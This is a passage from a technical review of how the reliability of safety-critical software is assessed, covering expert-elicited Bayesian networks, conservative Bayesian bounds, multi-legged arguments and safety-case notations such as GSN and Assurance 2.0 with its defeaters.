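Courtois's model covers only the first phase of development. The NRC-sponsored network by Chu and colleagues covers all five phases and includes 125 nodes that represent how well the developers carried out particular activities.

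The team kept the tables small by drawing arrows from the overall quality of each phase to its activities. Each activity's table then needs only nine entries. If the 12 development activities in the requirements phase had all pointed to the quality node instead, its table would have had 531,441 combinations. The team had to assume that the activities are independent of each other once the quality of the phase is known. Some of the experts they consulted objected that the activities affect each other. The team agreed that weak dependencies might exist but ignored them for simplicity.

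Experts also suggested adding staff quality. The team declined because it thought the activities already reflected this. Courtois's model, by contrast, ranks the designers' competence second among the five influences on the design process. Neither study has outcome data that could show which choice is better.

Seven nuclear software experts supplied probabilities for the tables, but only two completed the whole questionnaire. They disagreed most about the chance of catching defects left over from an earlier phase. In one case, three experts put it at 75 to 85%, while two others said 30% and 12%. When the team split the experts into an optimistic and a pessimistic group, the chance of catching such defects during design was 73% for the optimists and 31% for the pessimists.

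For the two trial systems, the team tested the effect of disagreement by dropping the two most unusual answers to each question. The expected number of remaining defects fell from 6.0 to 4.3 for the American system and from 9.9 to 7.5 for the Korean one, and the standard deviations fell by about 40%. The NRC report describes this as less uncertainty in the calculated reliability. That seems too generous, because leaving out the people who disagree always makes the rest look more certain. When experts split into two camps, an assessor would learn more from the failure probability that each camp's answers imply.

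The trials did not test the network independently either, because the team had already used the anomaly reports from both systems to adjust its tables, assuming that the reports recorded every defect found. Even after this adjustment, the network implies that the American developers found and removed about 115 defects, while the reports list 9. For the Korean system, it implies about 124 by the end of testing, while the reports list 33. The developers may well have fixed many defects without reporting them, but if so, the assumption behind the adjustment was wrong.

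These errors affect the final failure probabilities less than one might expect. The results imply a rate of about 1 failure in 10,000 demands for each remaining defect, which the team derived from the operating record of nuclear protection software and the number of defects the network predicts for a typical program. If the network predicted ten times too many defects for every program, the rate per defect would be ten times too low, and the two errors would roughly cancel.

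The network therefore mainly adds a comparison with typical software. The estimate is 6.0 remaining defects for the American system and 6.4 for a typical program, so the American system's estimated failure probability is close to the one the operating record already suggested. The comparison could still be useful to an assessor, but it is weaker evidence than a figure derived independently from how the developers worked.

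### What regulators have done with the method

Contractors wrote the 2018 report, and according to its opening pages, their views are not necessarily those of the NRC. They describe the NRC's licensing of digital systems as based on deterministic criteria, which means checking the design against fixed engineering requirements instead of calculating how often it will fail. The NRC has encouraged probabilistic risk assessment since 1995, but the contractors found no consensus on how to include digital systems in those assessments.

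ONR asks for numerical claims about software, but wants them supported by its two argument legs. Korea's nuclear regulator funded the work in *Development of Reliability Measurement Method and Tool for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Software*, which applies its own tool to a reactor protection system and finds that the tool supported the assessment effectively. Funding such research is a much smaller commitment than accepting its numbers in a licence application.

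Chu and colleagues recommend repeating the work with records from a real nuclear software project and with more operating data to relate defects to failures. They relied on expert opinion largely because the development records they needed were proprietary. A regulator that wanted better tables could start by asking vendors for those records.

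## Worst-case probability claims and separate lines of argument

Courtois supplied hundreds of probabilities for a network that covered one phase of development. Few assessors could do that, but many could make a single statement such as "I am 99% confident that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands". One way to use that statement is to assume the worst about everything the assessor left unsaid. Building separate arguments for the same claim also demands less of the expert, because a mistake in one argument matters less.

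### The worst case behind a single statement

The original requirement for the protection software at Sizewell B was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that some people seemed to reason that since they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. The paper examines whether this reasoning is justified.

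Suppose an expert is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most y, and says nothing more. The plant's safety case needs the chance that the software fails on its next demand. This is the average of all the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how strongly the expert believes in each. The average is highest if the whole confidence of 1 − x sits exactly at y and the whole doubt of x sits at 1, which means software that always fails. The chance of failure is then

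y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The chance can't be higher than this bound, whatever else the expert believes. The bound is never smaller than the doubt x. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000 with y at 1 in 10,000, the expert needs about 99.91% confidence. At 99% confidence the bound is slightly over 1 in 100, so the Sizewell reasoning would be wrong by a factor of ten.

A stated confidence of 99.91% wouldn't deserve much trust anyway, because people who claim to be that certain tend to be overconfident. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the bound too conservative to be useful without further evidence.

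### Adding failure-free operation

The bound is so high because it allows for software that always fails, a possibility that one successful demand rules out. Bishop and colleagues proved that after n successes, the worst set of beliefs still has the confidence at y, but the doubt moves from certain failure to a failure probability high enough to do harm and low enough for the software to have survived n demands by luck. That probability shrinks as n grows.

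Researchers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. They consider every prior that fits what the expert said, update each one on the evidence, and report the least favourable result. The table applies Bishop and colleagues' formula to a case where an expert wants to claim that the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
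|---|---|
| 99.91% | 0 |
| 99% | 4 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 73% | about 135 |
| 50% | about 310 |

The expert's confidence is still a judgement, but an error in it has a limited effect once there are tests. If the expert says 99% and should have said 73%, the testers need about 135 demands instead of 4, but any serious test of the shutdown software will run thousands.

However, a low chance of failure on the next demand is a weaker result than high confidence in a bound. The expert who began 90% confident in a bound of 1 in 10,000 and has seen 44 successes is, in the worst case, still only just over 90% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. This is because software slightly worse than that would usually pass 44 tests too. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 830 successes, which is still far fewer than the 3,000 required by the testing rule. The difference comes entirely from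 the expert's prior belief.

Each question also needs its own worst case. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the bound for the next demand to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. Before any tests, the expert with 90% confidence has a bound of about 10% for the next demand. The worst case behind that bound is a 10% chance that the software always fails and a 90% chance that it fails once in 10,000 demands, which gives an 86% chance of surviving all 500 demands in its lifetime. Treating the bound as an independent 10% chance of failure on each demand would instead give practically no chance of surviving them all. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this kind for software that already has an operating record.

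### Going below the stated figure

However long the software runs without failing, the bound on the probability of failure on the next demand never falls below y. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the expert is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 2,000. After 1,000 successful demands, the bound is within 1% of that figure, and further successes can hardly improve it. Most experts would find this unreasonable, since they would expect a very long record without failures to support a much stronger claim.

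To make a stronger claim, the expert has to judge how likely smaller failure probabilities are. Bishop and colleagues suggest asking for the chance that the software has no faults. They think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple, formally verified program might be perfect than whether a complex one fails extremely rarely. If the expert in the example gives perfection a 50% chance, 1,000 successes lower the bound to about 1 in 5,300.

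But tests are a poor check on that 50%, as Delic and colleagues' four priors showed. So the objection that everything depends on opinion is much stronger for claims below y than for claims above it.

Another option is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) interprets aircraft certification in this way. About 1,000 test flights can't support a prediction about the 100 million or more flights that an aircraft type may make, but they might support one about a small fleet for its first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for a larger fleet over the next six. The evidence is weakest at the start, but few passengers are flying on the aircraft then.

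### Self-driving cars

Road testing alone would take too many miles, so *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to take account of what assessors know before the tests.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion checks, and wants to be 95% confident of a looser bound. If that bound is one error in 1 billion checks, the paper's formula requires about 840 million checks without an error, while the testing rule requires 3 billion.

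A hundred cars, each making ten checks a second, would complete 840 million checks in about ten days. But the formula treats the checks as independent, and two checks a tenth of a second apart concern nearly the same scene. Salako and Muhammad concede that assuming independence is an approximation at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent.

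Their main result concerns what happens after a single error. The monitor can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log records only that an error occurred, a finite number of further successes will bring the assessor back to 95%. But if the log shows that the error was a needless intervention, and the assessor has stated beliefs only about the overall error rate, no number of successes is enough. Those stated beliefs are consistent with a further belief that good monitors almost never intervene needlessly and that all their errors are missed dangers. Under that further belief, one needless intervention is overwhelming evidence that this monitor is bad.

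An assessor with less detailed data therefore gets a more favourable answer, even though both calculations assume the worst. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already warned that naive attempts at conservatism can produce optimism. Scrapping a monitor over one needless intervention in a billion checks would be strange, so the sensible response is to ask the assessor to justify a minimum rate for each kind of error. If they can, even for a rate as small as 1 in 10^15, a finite number of successes is enough again.

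*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers how much a car's winter record should count when it drives in the same city in summer. In its example, an assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous and 14% of winter ones are. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios is 84.4%. This rises to 89.9% if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios, which the paper estimates can replace about 120 summer ones.

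The 84.4% can't be the worst case. Someone could put 80% of their belief on a summer failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and 20% on one just above 1 in 1,000, which is consistent with everything the assessor said. By Bayes' theorem, 200 clean summer scenarios would leave that person only 82.7% confident. The estimate of how many summer scenarios the winter record can replace is therefore doubtful too. This kind of mistake is at least easy to expose, because a critic needs only one set of beliefs that fits the assessor's statements and gives a lower confidence.

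### Two legs and their shared doubts

ONR already asks for separate argument legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) tries to calculate what a second leg adds. In its example of a testing leg, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than 1 in 1,000, provided that the tests represent real demands. If the assessor has 1% doubt about that assumption, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below 1%.

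A proof has no statistical doubt, but it relies on the specification being right. Suppose an assessor has two proofs of the same claim, each resting on a different assumption, and has 10% doubt about each assumption. The claim can be false only if both assumptions are wrong. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the second assumption is wrong in half of the cases where the first is, the chance is 5%.

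The table also shows a testing leg combined with a proof. The tests would give 90% confidence if their assumption were certainly true, but with 10% doubt about that assumption, they alone give 81%. The proof alone gives 90%.

| Chance that both assumptions are wrong | Confidence from two proofs | Confidence from tests and a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 94.5% |
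| 10% (always wrong together) | 90% | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood consider independence unlikely. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they misunderstood the plant, so they should also worry about the specification. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail together for a similar reason. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study which found that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of measured physical constants for more than a century, even though rival laboratories checked each other's work.

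Evidence from one leg can also affect another. A single test failure refutes a proof that the software has no faults, but the testing leg may still hold, because one failure in 6,636 tests still supports 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000.

Developers could try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to be wrong together. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect that each line of argument would then have to assume less and would therefore need more evidence.

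### Good news that lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a testing leg and a proof leg with a small belief network. The proof depends on the specification being correct, and the tests depend on the oracle, which decides whether each output is right. The model is deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the software always passes verification if the specification is wrong and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

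In one example, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. The claim is that the software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. A successful proof alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, clean tests alone leave 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 0.9%. With other settings, the second leg helps much more. In the best case described, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and both together leave 4.5%.

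Littlewood and Wright then searched by computer for settings in which a second leg does harm, and found this one.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The tests and the proof each raise confidence on their own. But an assessor who has seen the tests and then learns that the proof succeeded should become less confident.

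The expert in this example starts with only 0.034% doubt about the specification, but thinks the software has about a 1% chance of being perfect. If the specification is correct, verification will almost certainly find a fault, so the software has less than a 1% chance of passing. If the specification is wrong, the software is sure to pass. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification, so by Bayes' theorem it raises the expert's doubt about the specification to almost 4%.

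When there are no tests, the proof reduces the total doubt. If the specification is correct, a pass means that the software is almost certainly perfect, so the proof removes most of the original 20% doubt and adds a smaller doubt about the specification. After 10,006 clean tests, nearly all of the original doubt is already gone, and the proof mainly adds the new one. The tests can't remove the new doubt, because the expert believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is wrong too in about 96% of cases, and a wrong oracle would have passed any software.

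Tests can have this effect without a proof. In another example, 17,921 clean tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. The expert had expected about seven failures in that many tests, so seeing none suggested that the oracle was broken.

These settings are extreme, and Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs. They suspect that the pessimistic assumptions exaggerate the effect, and they found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a successful proof. Still, they were surprised to see the effect in a network of only six nodes, and they took it as a warning against trusting the output of larger ones. Given their explanation, testers could reduce the doubt that the two legs share by planting known faults in the software and checking whether the oracle reports them.

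### How much independence to claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, still recommend multiplying the doubts when the lines of argument really are diverse. In their example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests give 95% confidence in the claim, and tools that analyse the code without running it give 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

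They then multiply this by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the tests alone. This seems too low, because an assessor who found that the legs weren't diverse would still have the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby's analysis of overlapping legs gives a better fallback. If one leg removes only concerns that the other has already removed, the combined confidence is that of the stronger leg, here 95%.

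When assessors don't know how far the legs overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the result under different assumptions and investigating further if the difference matters. For these two legs, the result is 95% if they overlap completely and 99.5% if they are independent. For two weak legs at 49% each, the corresponding figures are 49% and 74%, and the result reaches 98% if the legs remove entirely different concerns. Littlewood and Wright's example shows that the result can fall below even the complete-overlap figure, because a second leg can cast doubt on the first.

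None of these papers offers a way to measure the dependence between two real legs. An assessor can at least list the assumptions behind each leg and look for any that both legs share, such as the correctness of a requirements document that the developers used to write both the specification and the oracle.

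## Arguments structured in words and logic

Engineers can list the assumptions behind an argument without estimating a probability. Several methods of writing safety cases build on such lists, so that a reader can check each step whether or not anyone has quantified the result.

### Toulmin's six elements

In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six elements. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces all of today's notations for safety arguments back to this model. The table shows the model applied to the shutdown software.

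| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts that support the claim | The software passed 3,000 simulated demands |
| Claim | The conclusion | It fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands |
| Warrant | The link from the data to the claim | The failure-free testing rule |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | The mathematics of the rule, and a study of how closely the simulated demands resemble real ones |
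| Qualifier | The strength of the claim | "With 95% confidence" |
| Rebuttal | Circumstances in which the claim might be untrue | The program that marks the tests may have missed a failure |

An engineer who writes "it passed 3,000 tests, so it is reliable enough" has given only the data and the claim. Someone who knows Toulmin's model of argument can ask for the other four parts, which are the warrant, backing, qualifier and rebuttal.

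Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers Toulmin's influence on safety cases unfortunate. In logic, people can check the reasoning without knowing anything about the subject. For example, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. Rushby thinks safety cases should keep it.

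### Two notations

Most engineers who draw their safety arguments use one of two notations. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In both, the main claim is at the top of a tree, with subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. GSN calls a claim a "goal", an argument step a "strategy" and a piece of evidence a "solution". It also has boxes for assumptions and context, such as the list of hazards the argument covers.

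CAE and GSN diagrams differ in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, but Rushby considers their difference in emphasis more important. CAE users write a justification for each step, which can be long, while a GSN diagram is meant to convey the overall thrust of the argument through its structure.

Rushby's main complaint about both is that nobody has fully defined what some of their elements mean. This matters most when several teams write one large case. One team may show that a valve closes within two seconds, assuming normal oil pressure, and another may rely on that claim when analysing an accident in which the pressure drops. GSN lets the second team point to the first team's claim, but Rushby found no tool that checked whether the assumptions still held.

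### One argument in prose and in outline

Here is a small safety argument in prose: "The shutdown software passed 3,000 simulated demands. By the failure-free testing rule, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands."

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, take apart an argument of this kind. The outline below adapts their result to the shutdown software.

- **Claim:** with 95% confidence, the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.
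  - **Subclaim:** the software handled 3,000 demands in a row correctly, and the testers saw no other failures.
    - **Evidence:** the test report.
  - **Side-claim:** the testing rule applies, because the simulated demands are independent and come in the same mix as real ones.
  - **Subclaim:** the test process was sound.
    - **Subclaim:** the oracle marks each output correctly.
    - **Subclaim:** the testers followed the procedure and recorded the results accurately.
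    - **Subclaim:** they tested the version that the plant will run.
    - **Side-claim:** nothing else could have made the test process unsound.

The outline includes all three of Thomas's conditions for counting tests, which the prose omitted. The wording of the first subclaim also changed. Bloomfield and Rushby began with "passed N tests" and then asked whether that could be true of unreliable software. It could, because almost any software will eventually pass 3,000 tests if failures along the way don't count.

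Bloomfield and Rushby also ask what evidence would show that the oracle is correct. Suppose the developers validated it thoroughly on the previous version of the software, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the validation is then of no value. That seems too harsh, because the validation still makes a general defect in the oracle less likely. However, it doesn't show that the oracle is correct for the requirements that changed.

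Writing the outline doesn't by itself reveal missing assumptions, since an engineer who had never thought about a log file filling the disk could write the whole outline. But a colleague who had thought of it would know which line to dispute.

### Separating safety from confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon proposed splitting such an argument in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must help to explain how the developers dealt with a hazard. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument, such as the quality of the test plan and the competence of the staff.

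They thought mixing the two produced long, rambling documents, because authors included anything that might be relevant to safety, "just in case". The important steps were hard to find, and some were missing.

The author connects the two arguments by putting a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, on a link in the GSN diagram. The link may be between a claim and its subclaims, a claim and its evidence, or part of the argument and its context. Each rectangle has its own confidence argument, in which the author must give grounds for believing the link, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explain why they are too small to cause concern.

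Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps assurance deficits, and point out that a reviewer can use them to decide where to look for evidence against the claim. If nobody has analysed the code for infinite loops, for example, the reviewer can ask how likely such an analysis would be to find one.

For the shutdown software, the whole branch about the test process would move into a confidence argument. This makes the safety argument easier to read, but it could mislead readers about what the claim depends on. If the oracle is faulty, the tests may provide no evidence, so its correctness is as essential as the test results. Other claims only add reassurance. Rushby's example is a rule in the aircraft software guidance DO-178C that requirements should be verifiable, which makes it easier to trust the checks on them. Readers of a confidence argument need to know which of its claims are essential.

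### Deductive steps and machine checking

In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive argument, true premises make the conclusion likely, but new evidence could still show that it is false. Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, wants all the reasoning in a safety case to be deductive, so that any uncertainty is in the premises.

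Rushby would leave the checking of the logic to a computer so that people can concentrate on the premises, as Delic and colleagues proposed for calculations. A machine-checked proof removes what Rushby calls logic doubt but leaves epistemic doubt, which is doubt about whether the premises are accurate and complete.

Rushby tried this on a published example of a safety argument that covered three hazards. For one catastrophic hazard, the evidence was a fault tree that gave a probability below 1 in a million per year. According to a later paragraph, the developers had built the main protection system to integrity level 4, the highest in IEC 61508. When Rushby translated the argument into the language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, he found that this paragraph wasn't properly connected to the rest. Presumably the fault tree assumed a low failure rate for the software, and the integrity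 level was supposed to justify that assumption.

The missing step was therefore the one from a development standard to a failure rate, and Thomas and others found little evidence for that step. A careful reader might have noticed the gap without PVS in a six-paragraph example, but it would be much easier to miss in a real safety case of several thousand pages.

Rushby also adds a switch to each premise, so a reviewer who doubts a premise can turn it off and see which conclusions no longer follow.

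### Five kinds of step

Bloomfield and Rushby developed these ideas into a method called Assurance 2.0. It allows only five kinds of step, which they call blocks.

| Block | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Reliable enough" becomes "fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one about something else | A claim about the code becomes a claim about its specification |
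| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim about what someone measured | The test report supports "3,000 demands in a row without a failure" |

A block can have a side-claim, which states what must be true for the step to be deductive. For example, if an author splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the list contains every hazard and that the argument covers them both individually and in combination. An author who can't yet make a step deductive can add the side-claim "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a reminder.

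Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also require authors to separate what they measured from what they conclude. In their Second World War example, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These counts seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but they came only from planes that had survived. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back.

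To judge whether evidence supports the useful conclusion, the assessor asks how likely the same evidence would be if the conclusion were false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence E when the claim C is true with its probability when C is false:

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

Suppose the shutdown software fails on either 1 in 10,000 demands or 1 in 1,000, and the claim is that it fails at the lower rate. The chance that it handles 3,000 demands without failing is 74% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher rate, so the measure is about 0.87. If "passed 3,000 tests" allows some failures, both chances are almost 100% and the measure is close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend asking the question informally, without calculating anything.

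### Recording objections

A defeater is a stated reason why a step in the argument, or its evidence, might not hold. In Assurance 2.0, anyone can attach one to any part of the diagram. For example, an engineer might attach "a log file survives every restart and slowly fills the disk" to the side-claim that the demands are independent. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle a defeater once it is attached.

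Until someone investigates the defeater, the software tool marks the side-claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. If the investigation confirms the problem, the developers have to change the argument and perhaps the system. If the investigation shows that the operators always clear the log, this fact becomes a second defeater, aimed at the first. The tool then restores the original claims, and both defeaters can stay in the file for later readers.

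The tool marks a challenged claim as unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. For example, the shutdown software might meet its target despite the log file.

Some confirmed problems are too small to be worth fixing, and developers can accept these as residual doubts if they justify the decision. Small doubts can add up, though. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, people have to review by hand the questions that a code analysis tool can't settle. Ten such reviews might be acceptable, but not a hundred. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set thresholds like this for their own systems.

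The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that its developers have dealt with every credible objection and are confident that no remaining objection would change the verdict. Bloomfield and Rushby borrowed this standard from philosophers who study when a belief is justified.

### Arguing by elimination

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University, made defeaters the main content of the argument. In their method, eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people list reasons to doubt it and rule them out. Francis Bacon had proposed establishing scientific theories in this way in 1620. Engineers have used the method on the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN.

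*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines the three kinds of defeater that users of eliminative argumentation look for. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, such as a report of a failed shutdown. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a test report that describes an older version. An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the reasoning, such as the assumption that the demands are independent. Goodenough and colleagues suggested reporting how many of the defeaters had been resolved, but *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that they did not define how much resolving each one adds to confidence.

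Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a newly installed electric light to compare the two styles of argument. The ordinary argument is that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, so the light is OK. The eliminative argument starts from the opposite claim, "the light is faulty", and refutes each reason it might be.

Assurance 2.0 is meant to support both styles, but its published rules don't let the eliminative argument succeed. The rules treat the possible faults as alternatives. If any alternative is true, the claim above it, "the light is faulty", is true, and otherwise that claim is unsupported. So even when the electrician has ruled out all three faults, "the light is faulty" is unsupported rather than false, and "the light is OK" is unsupported too.

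The rule's caution is justified because the light might have a fourth fault. A better rule would let "the light is faulty" become false if the evidence also supported a side-claim that the list of faults is complete. The ordinary argument needs the same side-claim, so eliminative argumentation doesn't avoid the problem of completeness. It may still help in practice, because someone trying to think of faults is less likely to look only for favourable evidence.

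### Whether real arguments can be deductive

Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2011 that inductive arguments typically dominate safety cases. Graydon, one of the four authors, later questioned whether making them deductive achieves much. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), he gives a typical example of an inductive argument: the developers looked adequately for hazards and dealt with all those they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. It is inductive because an accident could still reveal a hazard they missed. Replacing "looked adequately for hazards" with "found all the hazards" would make the argument deductive, but nobody can be certain that they found them all, so the change only moves the uncertainty from the reasoning to a premise.

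Bloomfield and Rushby would agree that the uncertainty remains, and part of their purpose is to move it into separate claims, such as "We found all the hazards", that need their own evidence and can have their own defeaters. They argue that when subclaims only "strongly suggest" a conclusion, either the step is wrong or a subclaim is missing, and the missing subclaim could hide a safety flaw.

This is a good reason to try making each step deductive, even if the attempt fails. But when the attempt appears to succeed, a reader who sees a valid proof may forget that it rests on a weak premise, such as "we found all the hazards". No search could establish that, and "we looked adequately" would be an honest description of what the developers know.

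### What symbols and diagrams add

Graydon also looked for evidence that formal arguments help. From 72 candidate papers, Graydon selected 20 that discussed recording safety or security arguments in symbols or deductive logic. Few of them explicitly claimed a benefit, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Managers, operators and maintenance engineers all need to understand why a system is safe, but many of them can't read formal logic.

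Symbols can make a doubtful premise look settled. Graydon gives the example of a rule that an aircraft's thrust reversers must work only on the ground, written as "¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en". A computer can work out what follows from this rule, but it can't check whether the aircraft's sensors set "on_grnd" correctly during a bumpy landing.

Assurance 2.0 avoids part of this problem because people write its claims in ordinary language. The tool then checks only that the steps connect and that no defeater is still open. It can't check whether a step makes sense, so it accepts each one until somebody objects. People therefore have to judge the written justification for every step, as well as the evidence at the bottom of the tree. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming to automate some of the analysis of meaning.

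Hawkins and colleagues say that diagrams make the structure of an argument clearer but can't ensure that the argument is good. The outline of the testing argument above exposed the hidden assumptions without boxes or arrows. Most of the benefit came from asking what each step needs. A diagram may make it easier to keep track of the answers in a large case, but this is a smaller benefit.

### When to stop looking for defeaters

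A weakness of indefeasibility as a standard is that nobody can know they have considered every objection. In the slides for *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby first defines it as being so confident that no new information would change the verdict, then more realistically as being unable to imagine any such information. Rushby accepts that meeting this standard justifies a belief but doesn't guarantee its truth, which would take omniscience.

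People are poor at noticing omissions. In the fault-tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues, experienced mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing from a short tree. When a team can't think of another defeater, there may still be some it hasn't thought of.

Bloomfield and colleagues left systematic methods of searching for objections to a separate report, but other work suggests some. A second team could write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. The developers could also work through *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which draws its categories from published cases but hasn't yet been tested with users. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines whether language models can suggest defeaters. Developers could use any of these methods to find objections they had missed, but none can show that the list is complete.

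A developer could refute fifty trivial objections and never mention the serious one, so a long list of refuted objections isn't reassuring by itself. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks for a written reason whenever somebody raises or dismisses a defeater, along with its severity and the assumptions behind it.

The decision to stop searching is therefore still engineering judgement, but others can inspect more of what went into it. An assessor who thinks of an objection can look up whether the developers considered it and why they rejected it. Not everyone thinks assessors should see this record. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Their tool can hide the defeaters from assessors who prefer to review the finished argument independently.

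### Using the existing notations better

Hawkins argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that the existing notations are good enough and that engineers need a better process for using them. The official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan had criticised the aircraft's safety case as essentially a paperwork exercise. The review also found that the purpose of safety cases was clear but that engineers had little practical guidance on writing them.

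In Hawkins's method, the developers write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it. They respond to each challenge before they write the next level, while the design can still change. They can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor for the problem. Independent reviewers examine the case at intervals, and the operators keep it up to date.

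Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The first version of the argument covers the hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes | A confidence argument about how engineers write and review the document |
| Users may modify the pump | A rebuttal, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
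| Users may not follow the guide | An operational argument about training and audits |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and a system for reporting new ones |
| Experience with earlier pumps shows a risk of allergic reactions, which the log omits | A new entry in the log and a new claim in the argument |

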